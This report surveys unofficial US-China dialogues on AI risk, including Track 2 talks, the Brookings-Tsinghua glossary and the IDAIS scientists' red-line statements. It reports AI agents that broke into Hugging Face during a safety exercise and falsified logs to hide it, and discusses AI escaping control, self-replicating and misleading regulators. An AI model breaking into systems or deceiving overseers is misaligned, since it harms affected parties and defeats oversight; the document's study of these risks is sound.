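# US-China and other great-power cooperation on AI: who is working on it, and whether a public coalition is missing

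## What unofficial diplomacy is, and what a visible coalition would be

Unofficial diplomacy is contact between people from different countries who do not speak for their governments, such as scholars, retired diplomats and generals, and company experts. KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) described how think tanks and universities have run such meetings for decades, on subjects from nuclear disarmament to climate change. By 2019 the meetings also covered artificial intelligence. The United States and China compete hard over AI, but some of its dangers threaten them both. A terrorist group that gets a chatbot's help with a pathogen is a problem for either country. So is an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own) that accidentally breaks into a foreign hospital's network, if the victims mistake the break-in for an attack.

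A fair number of people in China and the West now work together on those dangers. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, has counted twelve unofficial dialogues between the two sides, according to the former US diplomat Jay Kimmel in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*. The US and Chinese governments have also resumed talks on AI. People in the field disagree about whether all this work is too little known, and whether wider attention would help or hurt it.

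### The three tracks

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks are official talks between governments, which is what most people picture as diplomacy, as USIP's *A Primer on Multi-track Diplomacy* observes. Track 2 talks are unofficial talks between people outside government. Track 1.5 talks are also unofficial, but some serving officials take part, usually in a personal capacity.

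The plainest example of Track 1 diplomacy is the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between Washington and Beijing, which Berkowitz (2026) reported in September in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. (The Trump administration prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".) Only Track 1 can commit a state. If two countries want a line for warning each other of a serious AI incident, their governments have to set it up and staff it, and someone with authority has to answer. Kimmel recalls that this failed during the spy balloon incident of 2023, when the US defence secretary tried to reach his Chinese counterpart on a crisis line and the Chinese military did not connect the call. Disputes over other issues can also disrupt official talks. After Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, China suspended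 talks on military matters, law enforcement and climate change.

Participants in Track 2, or unofficial, talks can speak more freely than officials because no foreign ministry has to endorse their proposals. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019. Zheng's *China, US must work together to prevent an AI arms race* describes the first three rounds, led by Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice-minister for foreign affairs, and John Allen, a retired US general who was then president of Brookings. The participants discussed which targets and data should be off limits for AI weapons, and how people should oversee military systems that use AI.

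That freedom is the main reason for holding unofficial talks. R. David Edelman, who takes part in the dialogue and used to work in the US government, said in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that officials have no time for hundred-hour dialogues and fifty-page studies. Outsiders can spend that time looking for places where two countries' policies might overlap, and the governments can then adopt the result or reject it and deny any involvement. Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology at Johns Hopkins University, joined several Track 2 talks in China in the summer of 2026. She told KPBS that people speak more candidly when nobody expects them to reach a public consensus.

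Governments sometimes use Track 2 meetings to test ideas at little risk. Sarah Beran was the top China official on the US National Security Council after Beijing cut off military talks in 2022. She told KPBS that her side used Track 2 meetings to float ideas about how the talks might resume, at what level and on what topics, then negotiated them through formal channels. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to restart the military talks in 2023.

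People in Track 2 cannot promise anything on behalf of a state. Global Brief (2015) suggested that "diplomacy" was the wrong word for what they do, since diplomacy belongs to those who represent a state. Officials also worry that an outsider who talks too freely may lead the other side to think a government has changed its position. Scott Kennedy, who takes part in talks run by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, told KPBS that Track 2 can buy time and prepare the ground, but that it needs some support from both governments and cannot fill the gap when they fail to lead.

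Track 1.5 dialogues include officials. In August 2026 about 40 people met in Beijing for the third round of a dialogue that began in 2023, according to Global Times' *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing* (2026), a report in a Chinese state newspaper. The hosts were the International Department of the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee and the Asia Society, an American non-profit. The agenda included AI, trade and science. Wang Yiwei, a professor at Renmin University in Beijing, told the paper that participants can discuss sensitive issues and take workable proposals to the departments that make decisions. Track 2 groups need another way to get their proposals to those departments.

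Talks on AI have a particular reason to mix officials with outsiders. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the people in both countries who know most about testing advanced models often have no political authority, and the people with authority cannot evaluate the models themselves. The Asia Society hosts a mixed dialogue, so it has some stake in the argument, but the gap it describes is real enough. On the US side alone, at least nine agencies and offices handle part of the subject, and none is clearly in charge. Including outsiders does not automatically close the gap. Xu and Sun (2024) complained in *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue* that most participants in Track 2 talks on AI came from foreign policy and the military, with few scientists or people from companies.

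In practice, the labels are used loosely. Beran was a serving official when she used Track 2. The Communist Party's International Department is not a ministry, but the party runs the state, so an American meeting its staff is hardly talking to private citizens. The book chapter *What Is Track Two Diplomacy?* says that Track 2 in particular "defies easy definition", and some practitioners prefer a loose term because it leaves them room to adapt. For most purposes, it is enough to ask whether anyone present can make commitments on a government's behalf, and whether anyone present works for one.

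### The Chatham House rule

Organisers of closed meetings often use the Chatham House Rule, named after the London think tank that created it. Participants may use what they hear, but they may not reveal the identity or affiliation of anyone who spoke or attended. The think tank adopted the rule in 1927, according to *Chatham House Rule*, a guide that RFF, an American research institute, wrote for its own events.

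Suppose an engineer from a Chinese company says at such a meeting that her firm would accept outside testing of its models if American firms did the same. A professor who was there may publish the idea the next morning, but he may not write that an engineer proposed it, name her company, or mention that anyone from the company came. The engineer can think aloud without her employer or government reading that she said it.

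Nothing in the rule's wording stops the host from announcing a meeting's date, subject or conclusions. (Chatham House offers "off the record" as an option for people who find the rule too weak.) But reporters can't attribute the ideas to anyone, which makes the meeting less newsworthy, so some of the obscurity of unofficial diplomacy comes from the rule itself.

### Why these two countries, and which risks

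Edelman calls the US and China the two most consequential parties in AI. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, describes a race in which the US is ahead and China is close enough to believe it can catch up. So a limit that only one of them observed would not cover a large part of the frontier, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. The race also explains why each suspects the other's proposals. Other countries want a say too. At a United Nations conference in Geneva in the summer of 2026, Edelman heard people ask for an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

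Four shared risks keep coming up in the talks.

The least disputed topic is misuse by non-state actors, meaning terrorists, criminals or anyone else who might use AI to build a biological weapon or hack a power grid. Neither government would benefit from such attacks. Kimmel asked veterans of official US-China talks and participants in current Track 2 talks on AI safety to rate twelve topics for value and feasibility. Three of these topics ranked near the top on the combined score: threats from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and explosives; biosecurity controls on models; and the danger from non-state actors.

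Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside anyone's control and that control is hard or impossible to regain. VOA pointed to a 2026 case in which nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during what was meant to be a safety exercise, and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. People could still contain the breach, so it doesn't meet the full definition, but it shows that AI agents can get into systems nobody sent them into.

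An accident of that kind could also cross a border. Kyle Chan of Brookings gave VOA the example of an AI system that shuts down a hospital in a cyberattack nobody ordered. The affected country's government would have to decide quickly whether it was a malfunction or an act of war, and it might decide wrongly. An incident channel is meant to reduce this third risk, that an accident is misread as an attack. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent likewise said in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) that the new dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

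The fourth is AI in nuclear command, where a machine's error or a forged signal could feed into a decision to launch. Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Bessent, Trump and Xi extended the idea in November 2026 to major military actions in general (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

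The two sides rank these risks differently. Chinese regulators still worry mostly about information security and whether AI-generated content obeys state rules, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), a report on that year's World AI Conference in Shanghai. It expected proposals about loss of control to get little support, and proposals about bad actors in the cyber, biological and chemical fields to do better. Loss of control is also not among the top topics in Kimmel's results. Sacks, however, hears "a sense of shared vulnerability" in the meetings she attends. Both accounts can be true, because the experts who attend Track 2 meetings are not the regulators who write the rules.

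### Four tests for a visible coalition

"Coalition" can mean almost anything, from a treaty bloc to a mailing list. A *visible coalition*, in the sense used here, has to pass four tests:

1. It has named member organisations in at least two rival powers.
2. Those members make a shared public demand.
3. It lasts. The members keep the demand up over time, and the organisation outlives a single conference or open letter.
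4. The press and legislators know that it exists and roughly what it wants.

This definition was written for this report. Other people could reasonably choose a different one, and a looser definition would make a coalition easier to find.

The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue passes the first and third tests, because it has two named institutions, one in each country, and has lasted seven years. The second test is harder. Fu Ying said publicly at a Tsinghua forum that she hoped for an inclusive international committee to govern AI, but as Zheng reported it, this was her own hope rather than a demand that both institutions had signed. Edelman values the dialogue because governments can disown what comes out of it, and a group with that purpose has good reason not to press them in public. The dialogue may therefore do its job very well without being a visible coalition.

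The tests also fit the two countries unevenly. An American group can lobby Congress, brief reporters and criticise the president. A Chinese organisation works under a party that controls the press and the legislature, so a public demand made in Beijing is usually one the authorities will tolerate, and recognition by Chinese legislators is weaker evidence of independent pressure than recognition in Washington would be. Applying the first test strictly therefore means asking how independent the Chinese member is. But it would be a mistake to rule out every organisation with state ties, because that would exclude nearly everyone with access to the government.

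### Absent, secret or unnoticed

When someone says that "nobody is working on this", they could mean any of three things.

Even if an incident channel has a name, the work needed to make it function may not have been done. After the September 2026 summit, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a channel would still need rules in each country that make companies report serious incidents, and a threshold, agreed between the governments, for telling the other side.

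It may exist in secret. Beran's soundings about military talks were an example, at least while they were going on. An outsider who searched the newspapers at the time could have wrongly concluded that nothing was happening. Publicity is a poor remedy in such a case because it could wreck the effort.

Unofficial diplomacy may also be public but little noticed. The Communist Party's International Department published an account of the Track 1.5 meeting in Beijing the same day, and state media covered it. Brookings publishes a podcast about its dialogue. If hardly anyone in Congress has heard of either, an organisation might find an audience for them without starting any new dialogues.

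One project can fall under more than one heading. For example, a dialogue's existence may be public while its discussions are closed under the Chatham House rule, and it may have no plan for what its members would do in an emergency. Public sources are not a reliable way to distinguish secret work from work that doesn't exist, so an effort that seems to be missing may exist in secret.

Some people think the rival powers lack a public coalition for cooperation on AI and need one. Others think the existing work succeeds because it is quiet. Still others think governments should keep cooperation with rivals on AI narrow or avoid it altogether.

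## Unofficial US-China dialogues on AI, security and trade

Americans and Chinese who do not speak for their governments have been meeting about AI since about 2018. Some groups discuss weapons and others discuss chips and tariffs, and several have recently begun discussing loss of control over AI. The dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) is the best documented.

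### The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue

*Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) counts fourteen full rounds of the dialogue since October 2019. The teams meet in neutral countries (Brookings, *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*), though they met online during the pandemic (Xu, 2025, *Dialogue turns spotlight on human-centered AI use*). More than forty people attended the fourteenth round, held over two days in Munich in February 2026 (CISS, 2026). A smaller meeting followed in Geneva that June, between rounds.

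Colin Kahl leads the American team. He was undersecretary of defense for policy under President Biden, according to the transcript of a public event at Brookings (2025). CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024) named seventeen people on the Chinese side. Most were scholars of international relations, and the others included a specialist in military law, a professor of human-computer interaction and two retired senior colonels from the Chinese military's National Defense University. The list ended with "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified".

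Much of the work has gone into vocabulary. By February 2023 CISS had proposed 64 terms and Brookings 42, and the teams had agreed on a joint reading of 25. A year later in Munich they discussed the first six, including "lethality", "autonomous weapons systems" and "human-machine interaction". For each term, the teams compared the definitions that the two governments' agencies had published, rather than trying to write a single one. Xu reported that Dong Ting, a fellow at CISS, said at a joint event in January 2025 that the aim was to understand why the two sides define things differently. The glossary came out in August 2024, and China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a student's prize essay, dates the latest update to January 2026.

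Kimmel warns that an agreement means little if the two countries define its terms differently, and somebody has to check for such differences before the governments sign. This work is slow, and it can look like a way of avoiding harder subjects.

A second working group, on scenarios, simulates typical military uses of AI, looks for points where something could go wrong, and tries to draft rules and emergency procedures for them. At the thirteenth round, in Dubai in November 2025, the teams ran exercises on the threat from non-state actors and on AI systems that behave inconsistently, according to CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025). The teams also discussed how to sort AI risks into tiers.

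The dialogue began with military AI and now covers most of the risks of frontier AI. The first six terms all related to weapons. By February 2026 the teams were trying to define "loss of control", and they were also discussing AI's effect on biological security and alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intended.

By April 2024 the two teams had agreed that the use of AI-enabled weapons should comply with international law, including the rules that attackers must distinguish fighters from civilians and must not cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. They also agreed that people should oversee such weapons, and that humans, not AI, must make the final decision to use a nuclear weapon. Biden and Xi endorsed the nuclear principle seven months later. Few governments would publicly object to these principles. The difficulty is deciding what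 "oversee" would mean for a particular weapon, so the glossary and the scenarios matter more than the list of principles.

The teams also publish essays, which explain the arguments better than the official summaries do. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, Chan built on remarks Kahl had made at a recent round and proposed common safety guidelines for AI models, so that a criminal refused by an American system could not turn to a Chinese one. He also wanted the two countries to share information about people who had tried to misuse models, and to set up emergency lines in case an attacker disguised an attack as the other country's work. Qi Haotian of Peking University largely agreed, but wanted small, separate steps that would not hold back economic development. Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings was more doubtful, because computers and biological laboratories have no large, distinctive footprint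 for inspectors to look for. He expected such measures to work only if the major powers stopped using the same technologies against each other. He ended by calling for a settlement between China and Taiwan, which is more than an AI dialogue can be expected to achieve.

Sisson opened a similar exchange on military AI in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, praised her attempt to rank which uses of military AI the two countries should try to govern first. But in the same paper, Xiao (2025) also wrote of "significant challenges that hinder genuine dialogue" while the two countries remain strategic rivals.

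The organisers describe uneven progress over seven years. Ryan Hass, who directs the China centre at Brookings, calls it "very jagged", because some meetings seem to achieve nothing and then the dialogue suddenly becomes more productive. R. David Edelman, his colleague in the talks, told Brookings that the participants work from mutual interest rather than mutual trust, and that the state of the wider relationship has constantly made the talks harder. The rounds, the glossary and the essays are all on record, so outsiders can confirm that the dialogue has lasted and produced work, but they can't tell which meetings achieved nothing.

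### Inside a round: Thailand, May 2024

DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* gives the fullest account of what people do at these meetings. It describes a round held in May 2024, around the same time as the first official US-China talks on AI, in a series that seems separate from the Brookings one. The article does not name the organisers. Its sources were Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general and the first head of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, and a former senior US official who asked not to be named. Both spoke before they left for Thailand, so they described what was planned for that meeting and what they remembered of earlier rounds.

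Each side begins by choosing its team. The most important members are former officials who still have friends in government and experts who can follow a technical argument. Organisers try to bring the same people back, and Kahl describes the Brookings and Tsinghua teams as "consistent". Before the Americans flew to Thailand, they told officials in the Pentagon's policy and emerging-technology offices their plans.

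Participants in these dialogues have to check whether they mean the same thing by their terms. Shanahan said the two sides had misunderstood each other about lethal autonomous weapons until both "put things down in print". An American might say "system" where a Chinese participant said "platform", and a correct translation did not make clear what either meant.

In one exercise, participants consider an incident in which one country's weapon hits the other's plane and kills the pilot. The organisers call the countries Green-Land and Blue-Land so that nobody has to defend a real government. The country that owns the weapon explains that it intended no attack and that an algorithm made a mistake. The participants quickly saw that nobody would believe this in a tense relationship. A general promise to use AI responsibly would not help either. The country would need evidence from before the accident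 that it had tested the weapon properly, and a credible investigation afterwards.

The group drafted standards based on that conclusion. Neither military is likely to let the other's investigators examine its weapons, so the standards covered how a country should test such a weapon, investigate its own accidents, and assure others that the weapon would stay out of service until the fault was fixed. The US team hoped to finalise the text in Thailand.

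The discussions can go badly. In one session on acceptable error rates, a Chinese participant suggested that 75% safety would be enough. When the Americans asked whether he would accept a 25% risk of an accident, he asked what the harm would be: "One dead American?" The former official thought the participant might have been joking.

Participants report back afterwards. The Americans had arranged to meet Pentagon officials again after the Thailand dialogue, and the former official also described a less formal "debrief over a beer" with old colleagues. The official hoped the Chinese participants did much the same, and assumed that someone at every meeting was there to collect intelligence on the Americans. This did not seem to bother anyone much, since the Americans wanted their views to reach Beijing and an intelligence report might get them there faster.

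In December 2024 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, released a text on testing military AI. It came from almost two years of Track 2 discussion among American, Chinese and international delegations, the last of which included Russians (CNAS 2024). This is probably the same project as the Thailand group's, an inference based on the close match in subject and timing. *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV* (test, evaluation, verification and validation), which appears to be a version of the text, calls for test data gathered in conditions as close as possible to real operations. It notes that real data may be scarce, since adversaries rarely cooperate in collecting it, and allows synthetic data to fill the gaps. The group planned to discuss the use of generative AI in making chemical and biological weapons next.

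### Chips, tariffs and AI safety in one document

The writer of Geopolitechs, a newsletter on technology policy, sat in on several discussions between American and Chinese experts in the months around the official talks of 2024. The Americans mostly wanted to know whether China took catastrophic risks seriously, while most of the Chinese were more worried about US export controls on chips and China's right to develop AI.

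Both subjects come up in the digital economy dialogue, which the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, a non-profit in New York, runs with the China-U.S. Green Fund. The eighth round took place in Beijing on 28–31 October 2025. The discussions were off the record, but the committee's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) sets out what the participants agreed and lists both delegations. Dennis Blair, a retired admiral and former US director of national intelligence, led eight Americans, including Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, and people from an insurer, a private equity firm and a technology trade association. Xu Lin, who chairs the Green Fund, led a larger Chinese group that included the executive secretary of China's semiconductor industry association. Xiao Qian of CISS also attended. Some people take part in several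 of these dialogues, so fewer people are involved than the number of dialogues suggests.

On AI, the participants recommended that neither country use cyber weapons against the other's AI data centres or critical infrastructure. They wanted leading laboratories and safety experts to hold a high-level dialogue on loss of control over AI, protected from other tensions between the two governments. They thought common standards for AI models were unlikely soon. A more realistic aim was "interoperability of evaluation methods", meaning that each country could use the other's methods of testing models. Vocabulary was a difficulty here too, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security".

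The group's trade recommendations went much further. It wanted a joint technical body to clarify which exports need a licence on national security grounds, and a process for removing companies from control lists. It suggested bringing Chinese batteries to American data centres and Chinese robots to American factories. It also asked Washington to ease conference visas for Chinese scholars in semiconductors and AI.

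Much of this would loosen restrictions that, according to the agreement, the Trump administration had largely carried over from Biden. The requests may simply reflect what people who work in trade and industry wanted when they met to discuss the digital economy. But a sceptic could reasonably conclude that safety cooperation comes with a request for chips, so anyone hoping to interest Congress in the loss-of-control proposal might prefer to present it in a separate document. The participants themselves suggested a separate discussion on AI, although they had commercial uses and commercial safety practices in mind.

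The agreement also says that Track 2 talks were often "the only functioning venue" for serious exchange. Participants have an obvious interest in saying so, but the claim was reasonable for AI in October 2025, because the official dialogue had met only once, in May 2024, and had no date for a second meeting.

### The companies in Geneva

AI companies took part in two meetings in Geneva in July and October 2023. The Financial Times revealed the meetings in January 2024, and other outlets repeated the story. OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere met people from Tsinghua and other state-backed Chinese institutions, according to Firstpost's *US-based AI companies like OpenAI, Anthropic have been secretly engaging* (2024). The Financial Times named the convener as the Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation. DailyAI reported that the big Chinese companies ByteDance, Tencent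 and Baidu were absent. Google DeepMind received a briefing but did not take part.

The meetings were about the safety of advanced AI, though Cohen (2024), in *U.S. Firms Worked Covertly with Chinese Experts to Brainstorm AI Policy*, also mentioned misinformation and threats to social cohesion. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies* noted that governments knew about the meetings, although most of the headlines describe them as secret.

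All these articles rest on the same report, which relied on unnamed people with knowledge of the talks, so the four outlets do not independently confirm it. The details are consistent and specific, and the main facts are probably right. But the Italian headline is wrong on one point. If the big Chinese companies stayed away, this was a meeting between Western companies and Chinese scholars. An American lab could say what it would be willing to do, but no one on the Chinese side could speak for a Chinese competitor.

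Since then, at least one large Chinese company has joined these discussions. CISS's podcast *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?* (2026) brought together people with long experience of Track 2 talks, including Fu Hongyu, who directs the AI governance centre at the research institute of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Part of the discussion was about what industry could add from first-hand experience.

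### Other meetings in 2025 and 2026

On 10 March 2026, the Safe AI Forum, an American group best known for organising scientists' dialogues, met Chinese scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai. They compared how the two countries regulate frontier AI and discussed international coordination, according to China Focus.

Six weeks later, three Americans spent six days in Shanghai and Beijing discussing loss of control over AI. *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) describes the trip. The three came from the Institute for Security and Technology, the AI Policy Network and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, and two of them had worked on AI or cyber policy in the US government. Steven Kelly presented a method from intelligence work in which analysts agree in advance on the signs that would precede a disaster, then watch for them. Karson Elmgren explained how developers might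 monitor AI systems too complex for people to supervise alone. Mark Beall drew on Western and Confucian philosophy to argue for restraint. They spoke at two conferences and, between them, met with researchers, officials and people from industry.

This was a visit, with no fixed Chinese partner and no numbered rounds. Kelly and colleagues came home convinced that there was a basis for structured talks. People who travel to China to promote such talks are likely to think so, and Kimmel's poll suggests that participants in unofficial talks are generally optimistic. The six he polled rated almost every topic as more feasible than the seven former US officials did. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of productive talks: nuclear risk, and the use of new AI models to fix security holes in open-source software. The poll can't settle which group is right, because it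 covered only thirteen people, whom one researcher found through personal contacts and referrals. But the gap is a reason for caution when a participant says that a meeting went well.

Some established security dialogues have also taken up AI. The Grandview Institute in Beijing and Inter Mediate, a British mediation organisation, have held three rounds of a dialogue on strategic stability that covers AI's effect on nuclear security. CUSEF, a Hong Kong foundation that supported the third round, reported that participants were willing to explore wider talks among the five recognised nuclear powers. The Asia Society's Track 1.5 dialogue, which had AI on its agenda in August 2026, included representatives of Chinese government agencies and local authorities, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026).

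| Dialogue | Organisers | Dates and rounds | Participants | Topics | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI and national security | Brookings; CISS at Tsinghua | Since October 2019; 14 rounds by February 2026 | Scholars, former officials, retired officers | Military AI, nuclear control, misuse, loss of control | Glossary, reports, essays |
| Digital economy | National Committee on U.S.-China Relations; China-U.S. Green Fund | Eighth round October 2025 | Former officials, scholars, industry | Chips, AI, 5G and 6G, trade | Agreement and delegation lists |
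| Thailand meeting | Not named by DefenseScoop | May 2024; series took up AI around 2018 | Former officials, military and technical experts | Weapons testing, accidents | Probably the CNAS text of December 2024 |
| Geneva meetings | Shaikh Group | July and October 2023 | Western AI companies; Chinese scholars and state-backed bodies | Safety of advanced AI | Press reports only |
| Strategic security and stability | Inter Mediate; Grandview Institute | Three rounds | Security experts | Nuclear deterrence, AI, crises | Summary by a supporter |
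| Track 1.5 dialogue | Asia Society; party's International Department | Since 2023; third round August 2026 | Officials and experts | AI, trade, science | Official account |
| Fudan workshop | Safe AI Forum; Fudan University | March 2026 | Researchers | Regulation of frontier AI | Account by Fudan |
| Visit to Shanghai and Beijing | Three US policy groups | April 2026 | Policy researchers, two of them former officials | Loss of control | Blog post |

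### How close the Chinese participants stand to their government

Chinese participants are usually much closer to the state than the word "unofficial" suggests. Fu Ying, who led the Chinese side in the early Brookings rounds, is a former vice-minister. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes Xue Lan, another leading Chinese figure in AI governance, as an important outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. CISS is part of a university but also does research for the foreign, science and finance ministries, according to *中欧人工智能与国际安全二轨对话阶段性报告*, its interim report on a similar dialogue with Europeans.

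In June 2026, Xiao Qian presented China's understanding of the key terms at a UN consultation on military AI in Geneva, drawing on official documents. The Chinese delegation met the Brookings team that same week. CISS (2026) reported that China's disarmament ambassador briefed the Chinese scholars on the government's positions during the trip and encouraged them to keep taking part in such discussions. A month earlier, CISS had held a seminar in China on the room for US-China cooperation on frontier AI. CISS's *The 99th Security and Strategy Seminar* (2026) lists experts from the Chinese military's National Defense University among the attendees.

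So an American who puts an idea to this team can expect someone in government to hear about it, which is an advantage because these dialogues depend on ideas reaching officials. But the American can't easily tell whether a Chinese colleague's answer is a personal opinion, the official position or something an official wants to test. China Focus says this doubt limits which joint projects Western researchers will take on.

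This context matters when reading the published essays. In the CISS collection of June 2026, Xiao calls for "a shift in mindset" in Washington and finds no comparable fault with Beijing. Sun Chenghao, another CISS fellow, advises against rushing into substantive military talks. Still, neither should be treated simply as a spokesman. Sun also writes that a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic, and suggests that experts review the decisions in those systems step by step to identify the dangerous ones. That proposal is more specific than the principle Xi and Biden endorsed. In the digital economy agreement, the Chinese side conceded that Beijing's restrictions on rare earth exports could reduce China's market share. The newsletter AI Safety in China notes that these experts' views are not government policy but help shape the debate in China.

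The American teams also have government ties, but these depend on who wins elections. Kahl served under Biden, and since January 2025 he has been taking ideas from the dialogues to an administration run by his former opponents. Xiao and her colleagues have worked under the same ruling party throughout.

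## Scientists' dialogues and the organisations behind them

Scientists from China and the West also meet to discuss the dangers of advanced AI, and they publish more than the security experts do. Their main forum is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which has met five times since October 2023. Each meeting has produced a consensus statement that participants sign by name.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

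Four people convened the first meeting. Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Stuart Russell teaches at the University of California, Berkeley. Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, founded Tsinghua's institute for AI industry research. The group met at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, just before the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. (Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* puts the scientists at Bletchley too, apparently by mistake.)

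According to *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, an announcement by Russell's research centre, CHAI, the signatories wanted governments, especially those of the leading AI nations, to prevent the worst outcomes and "rein in reckless competition". They proposed an international process for coordinating on advanced AI. They worried that AI might soon help terrorists develop weapons and might later escape human control. They also thought that AI systems that followed instructions could still destabilise existing institutions.

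The second meeting took place in Beijing in March 2024. Geoffrey Hinton, who won the Nobel Prize in Physics later that year, signed for the first time. The participants agreed on IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which proposed five limits:

- No AI system should have the means to replicate or upgrade itself unless people explicitly approve and help. This covers building new systems as capable as itself.
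- No system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
- No system should substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
- No system should be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- No system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it might cross one of the other lines.

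The last limit protects the other four, because a test is useless if the system can fool the people running it.

To enforce the limits, governments would register models and training runs above a certain size or capability. National regulators would adopt matching rules, international auditors would check those rules, and a country that fell short would lose access to global markets. Developers would have to show that their systems would not breach the limits. The signatories also asked AI developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

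Someone would still have to decide what "unduly" and "serious" mean. Whether the agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 crossed the fourth line, for example, depends on how much harm counts as serious.

On the second day the scientists took their proposal to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the AI company 01.AI. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an account from the organisers' side. That did not commit them to anything, but several people from Chinese companies signed the statement, including the chief executive of Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance. The World Economic Forum (2025) mentioned the Beijing statement when it proposed its own limits on AI behaviour, such as a ban on unauthorised self-replication.

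In Venice that September, the group considered what institutions would be needed. Its members signed IDAIS's three-part *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), calling on states to treat safety as an area for cooperation, separate from their competition over AI capabilities.

Emergency preparedness came first. Each country would set up an authority to detect and respond to AI incidents, and these authorities would write a global contingency plan together. An international body would bring the authorities together and make sure every state adopted minimum measures, including model registration and "tripwires", which are warning signs that trigger a response agreed in advance.

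The second part was a safety assurance framework. Developers would test their models against early-warning thresholds, which are capability levels that suggest a red line is close. A model below the thresholds would need only limited testing. If a model exceeded them, its developer would have to write a "safety case", a quantitative argument strong enough to convince the scientific community that the design is safe. States could require independent experts to approve the safety case before the developer trained the model further or released it. Developers would also have to monitor models after release, because a system that behaves well in testing may behave differently among other AI systems.

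This is a demanding standard. The signatories wrote that testing gives only a rough understanding of a model, and that the science needed to control systems more intelligent than people did not yet exist. If regulators applied the framework strictly, it could therefore stop the most advanced models until that science was developed.

The third part was research into how a state could verify what a developer or another state claims about its AI. The signatories suggested independent audits, software that records what was done, and mechanisms built into AI chips. They wanted new global funds to pay for the work, so that no single country or company controlled it.

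The Venice signatories included Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Sam Bowman, a researcher at the American AI company Anthropic. Fu Ying, who led the Chinese side in the early Brookings-Tsinghua rounds, signed in both Beijing and Venice.

By the Shanghai meeting in July 2025, the scientists thought one of the dangers they had warned about had begun to appear. They gave examples of AI systems that "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts", which is a form of misalignment. They asked governments to make developers evaluate their models rigorously, have people attack them to find weaknesses, and monitor them before and after release. They also called for "global verifiable red lines", with an international body to coordinate standards and checks, and for research into systems that are safe by design, so that developers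 don't have to add protections afterwards.

TMTPost (2025) reported that more than 20 experts, including Hinton, signed the text, and that Chen Jining, the Communist Party secretary of Shanghai, met Hinton and other guests that week. According to Yicai Global's *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*, Yao described the text as the first global call to keep AI under human control and aligned with human intentions. But Yao had already signed statements in 2023 and 2024 that asked for much the same thing, though the emphasis on evidence from existing systems was newer.

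The fifth meeting, at the Royal Society in London in April 2026, dealt with more immediate problems. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) lists all four founders among the signatories. The signatories predicted that within a year, people with very limited means would be able to carry out some cyberattacks that previously only states could manage, and that biological misuse would follow more slowly. They said the United States and China, along with other countries that build or evaluate advanced AI, have a particular responsibility to coordinate.

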